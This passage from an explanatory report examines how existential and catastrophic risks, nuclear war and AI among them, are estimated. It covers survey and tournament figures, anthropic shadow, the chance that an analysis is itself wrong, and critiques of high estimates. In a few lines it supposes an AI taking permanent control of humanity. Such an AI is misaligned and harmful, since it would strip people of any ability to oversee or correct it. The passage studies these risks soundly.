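The US government also has an assessment, but it contains no overall figure to add to the table. In 2022, Congress asked for a study of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues at RAND carried it out, reviewing the literature on six hazards in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). They found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain,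 and found too little evidence to conclude that AI would add a global catastrophic risk within the 30 years.

Willis and colleagues at RAND chose not to make probabilities their main result. Astronomers can use craters and orbits to estimate how often large asteroids strike, but nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI, and putting probabilities for the two side by side would hide that difference. The team instead rated how well researchers understand each step. They had high confidence that extinction is permanent, medium confidence about how people recover from catastrophes short of collapse, and low confidence about whether people would recover from a collapse of civilisation. Low confidence means that new evidence could easily change the answer, not that recovery is unlikely.

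### Outcomes that the questions miss

Under the tournament's rules, a war that killed 99% of humanity would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction, whether the 80 million survivors fully recovered within a century or they and their descendants farmed by hand for as long as the Earth remained habitable. A war that left only 4,000 survivors would count as extinction, even if their descendants later repopulated the world.

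The chance of permanent loss therefore probably lies between the extinction estimate and the catastrophe estimate, which are far apart. If one in 20 catastrophes short of extinction caused permanent loss, the superforecasters' 1% for extinction would become 1.4% for permanent loss, and the experts' 6% would become 6.7%. If half did, the totals would be 5% and 13%. These totals still leave out cases where an AI takes permanent control without killing a tenth of humanity.

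In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Baum (2020) argues that quantifying the probability of a catastrophe requires accounting for its severity. The "risk" of nuclear war might mean the chance of one explosion, a billion deaths or a permanent collapse, and people who quote each other's figures often don't say which they mean.

### Use, collapse and failed recovery

A more useful estimate splits the chance of permanent loss through collapse into three parts:

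P(permanent loss) = P(use) × P(collapse, given use) × P(no recovery, given collapse)

This is a shorter version of the chain from the start of the report. "Use" means large-scale use, and "no recovery" includes extinction after the collapse. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Step | Higher numbers | Lower numbers | How far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the weapon on a large scale this century | 30% | 10% | 3 times |
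| Civilisation collapses, if they do | 10% | 1% | 10 times |
| People never recover, if it collapses | 4% | 0.1% | 40 times |
| Permanent loss | About 1 in 800 | 1 in 1 million | 1,200 times |

Under the higher estimates, civilisation would probably survive even a large attack, and people would recover from 96% of collapses. Permanent loss is very unlikely under both the higher and the lower estimates, but they differ by a factor of 1,200.

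Most of that gap comes from the third step, which researchers have studied least. If the two people agreed about the chance of war, their totals would still differ by a factor of 400, but if they agreed about recovery, the totals would differ by a factor of 30.

The overall estimate also depends on how the two views are combined. Someone who thinks each set of numbers is equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average, which puts the risk at about 1 in 1,700. That is close to the higher estimate because the lower one adds almost nothing to the sum. Taking the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten instead gives about 1 in 29,000, which understates the average chance of disaster.

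The split leaves out ways civilisation could suffer permanent loss without first collapsing. The third number, the chance of failed recovery, also depends on the weapon. Someone might reasonably put it at 4% after a nuclear war but at 90% if a hostile AI remained in control.

### Why the evidence is thin

Forecasters can check their estimates for car accidents or floods against thousands of past cases. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of Baum's paper, points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can measure their frequency from past events.

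The record is short even for the first step, nuclear use. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of use had been 3.6% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 81 years without it. At that rate, the chance of nuclear use by 2100 would be about 94%. But we would also expect 81 years without use if the yearly chance were one in 10,000. The record rules out very high rates, but it is consistent with nearly all the estimates that Willis and colleagues found.

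Near misses give some information about how likely a disaster is. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe an argument by Gordon Woo about asteroids. If an asteroid of a given size had a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, a century would probably pass without an impact, and a count of impacts would suggest no danger. Astronomers could make a better estimate by also counting the asteroids that narrowly missed. Nuclear false alarms might help in the same way, but historians have to judge how close an officer came to launching, while astronomers can use known physics to work out an asteroid's path.

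Survivorship bias makes the record even harder to interpret. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours, each with a 50% chance of extinction during its first century with nuclear weapons. Historians on the 500 or so surviving planets would find no past extinction, and neither would historians on 1,000 perfectly safe planets. The survivors therefore can't work out which kind of planet they live on from the absence of a past extinction alone. Researchers call this gap in the record an anthropic shadow.

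Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could largely correct for the problem when estimating the risk from natural hazards, because humans have survived those hazards for so long. The same correction is much weaker for nuclear weapons, which have existed for only 81 years.

The shadow is also weaker for disasters that leave many survivors. If a war had killed half of humanity in 1962, the other half's descendants would know about it, so the absence of such a war is evidence that it was not almost certain. An unrecovered collapse falls between this case and extinction. Its survivors would probably not be publishing estimates of existential risk, so everyone who does publish them lives in a world where industry has lasted.

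Models cannot fill all these gaps, because nobody has tested them on events of this size. Researchers can check a climate model against volcanic eruptions and a crop model against bad harvests, but they have no case in which most of the world's cities burned, trade stopped and the survivors had to rebuild industry on their own.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

When an analyst calculates a very small risk, the most likely way for the disaster to happen may be that the analyst made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this argument in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the analysis is sound. Then

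P(X) = P(X, if A) × P(A) + P(X, if not A) × P(not A)

A report gives only the first probability on the right, the risk if its own argument holds. Suppose a study puts the chance of extinction from some weapon at 1 in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the study is seriously wrong, and a 1% chance of extinction if it is, the total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times the study's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

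Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity. The model may leave something out. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. Finally, the arithmetic may be wrong even if the theory and the model are sound.

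These mistakes are common enough to matter. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments are even more likely to contain a mistake. A safety analysis for an American particle collider needed about 30 steps to show that the machine had less than a 1 in 500 million chance per year of producing matter that would destroy the Earth. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the analysis had ignored the anthropic shadow, and their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

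Physicists have quoted even smaller risks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that a larger collider in Europe would create a dangerous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence, even if the collider is safe.

The obvious objection to the formula is that an unsupported guess determines its answer. In the example, that guess is the 1% chance of extinction if the study is wrong, which nobody has measured. The table changes only that guess and keeps the study's figure and the 1% chance of error fixed.

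| Guessed risk if the study is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

Someone could choose the first row to get a frightening number or the last to get a reassuring one. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that we have very little idea what this probability should be. But dropping the term would also be a guess, because it assumes that a flawed study leaves no extra risk. A better approach is to ask what someone who had never read the study would believe. If a study of a pandemic contained a mistake, islands would still be remote and epidemics would still tend to run out of people to infect. Those facts would keep the guess well below 10% for most pathogens, but they would help much less with an organism or an AI unlike anything in the past.

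Independent arguments can also reduce the danger. If two studies each have a 1% chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If the risk when both are wrong is still 1%, the total falls to about 1 in 500,000. Studies that share a model or a data set, as many of those on severe nuclear winter do, give much less protection.

The correction matters little for larger estimates. It changes a 1 in 800 risk by only about 7% and hardly changes a 10% risk. For anyone who starts with a figure like Ord's 1 in 6, ordinary disagreement about the evidence matters far more than the chance of a hidden arithmetical mistake. If an estimate put the chance of catastrophe at 99.9%, allowing for mistakes would lower it.

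Critics also worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Weapons are different because they could cause mass death in a known way. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection concerns tiny probabilities, and that the claimed risks from AI are much larger. But Thorstad's model of later risks shows that a high probability alone does not give reducing the risk astronomical value.

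### The case against high estimates

People who think extinction is likely have more reason to study it or attend a conference about it, so the specialists who answer surveys may, on average, be more worried than the evidence justifies. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their results were probably subject to several biases. One is that people tend to give a higher total when a questionnaire splits a risk into many causes. Another is that vivid scenarios seem likely because they come to mind easily.

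The tournament gave the worried experts a good opportunity to persuade people who had no career in the subject, but they mostly failed. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the two groups' beliefs barely converged after months of debate. Even after reading the experts' arguments, the superforecasters, who had a record of good predictions, thought extinction six times less likely than the experts did.

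Sceptics can add that extinction and permanent collapse both require a long series of things to go wrong. Most pathogens would not reach everyone, soot from a nuclear war falls out of the air, and a few surviving regions could be enough to start again. Tonn and Stiefel's *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* (2013) found that none of the existing high estimates of extinction risk used a rigorous method suited to the problem. People who give high estimates may be giving too little weight to the many ways a disaster can stop short of extinction or permanent collapse.

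These are good reasons to distrust a figure such as 19%, but they do not show that the true figure is 1%. The superforecasters built their record on short-term questions, and Beard and colleagues report that such forecasters did much worse on questions more than a year ahead. It is also hard to reward accurate forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the reward if it happened. The two groups' failure to converge is no more a reason to doubt the experts than to doubt the superforecasters, since neither group persuaded the other.

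The tournament's questions about AI progress provide a partial test. According to Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI achieving a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. One miss could be bad luck, but a forecaster who had said 20% would have given the result almost nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' views on AI less weight than their record on other subjects would suggest.

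The mathematics competition result is much weaker evidence about extinction. A forecast of extinction from AI combines the chance that very powerful AI arrives with the chance that it then kills nearly everyone. If the superforecasters had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and now thought it certain, their 0.38% estimate would double to 0.76%, still only a quarter of the experts' 3%. Faster progress alone could close the gap only if they had given powerful AI no more than about a one in eight chance of arriving this century. The rest of the disagreement must be about what such a system would do and whether people could stop it, which a mathematics competition does not test.

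### What the methods can support

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources and rated ten methods of estimating existential risk on four criteria. The table gives their ratings for six of the methods. "Rigour" is how well a method uses the available evidence, and "uncertainty" is how well it handles what nobody knows.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Usefulness for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from past events or simple models | Low | Low | Low |
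| Fault trees, which map how a system could fail | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | Low |
| Averaging a survey of experts | Medium | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Medium |

By these ratings, the 2008 survey and Ord's figures come from two of the weaker methods. Nearly half of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on personal opinion. Readers can use such numbers to see which dangers informed people worry about most and roughly how much they disagree, but not to tell whether a risk is 2% or 4%.

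Simple calculations from data can rest on just as much judgement, even though they may look more objective. Two sets of researchers estimated the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used a model that multiplies the chance that a worker is infected by the chance that the infection spreads outside, yet their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Such a model can show which assumption most affects the result, but the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

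Large scientific models are more reliable on the questions they were built to answer, such as how much a given amount of soot would cool the Earth. But a single probability for the whole chain of events leading to unrecoverable damage would have to combine a good model of one step with guesses about the others.

For those other steps, Beard and colleagues recommend more structured discussion. In the Delphi technique, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, then answer again. This can expose mistakes and show why people disagree, although a group can still converge on the wrong answer.

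David Manheim tried a related approach with infectious disease specialists, who at first disputed whether a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. All but one came to accept that it was possible. The one who still disagreed now gave a reason that others could examine, which was that public health authorities would always stop the disease in time. None was willing to be quoted, because they feared that even discussing such an event would damage their reputations.
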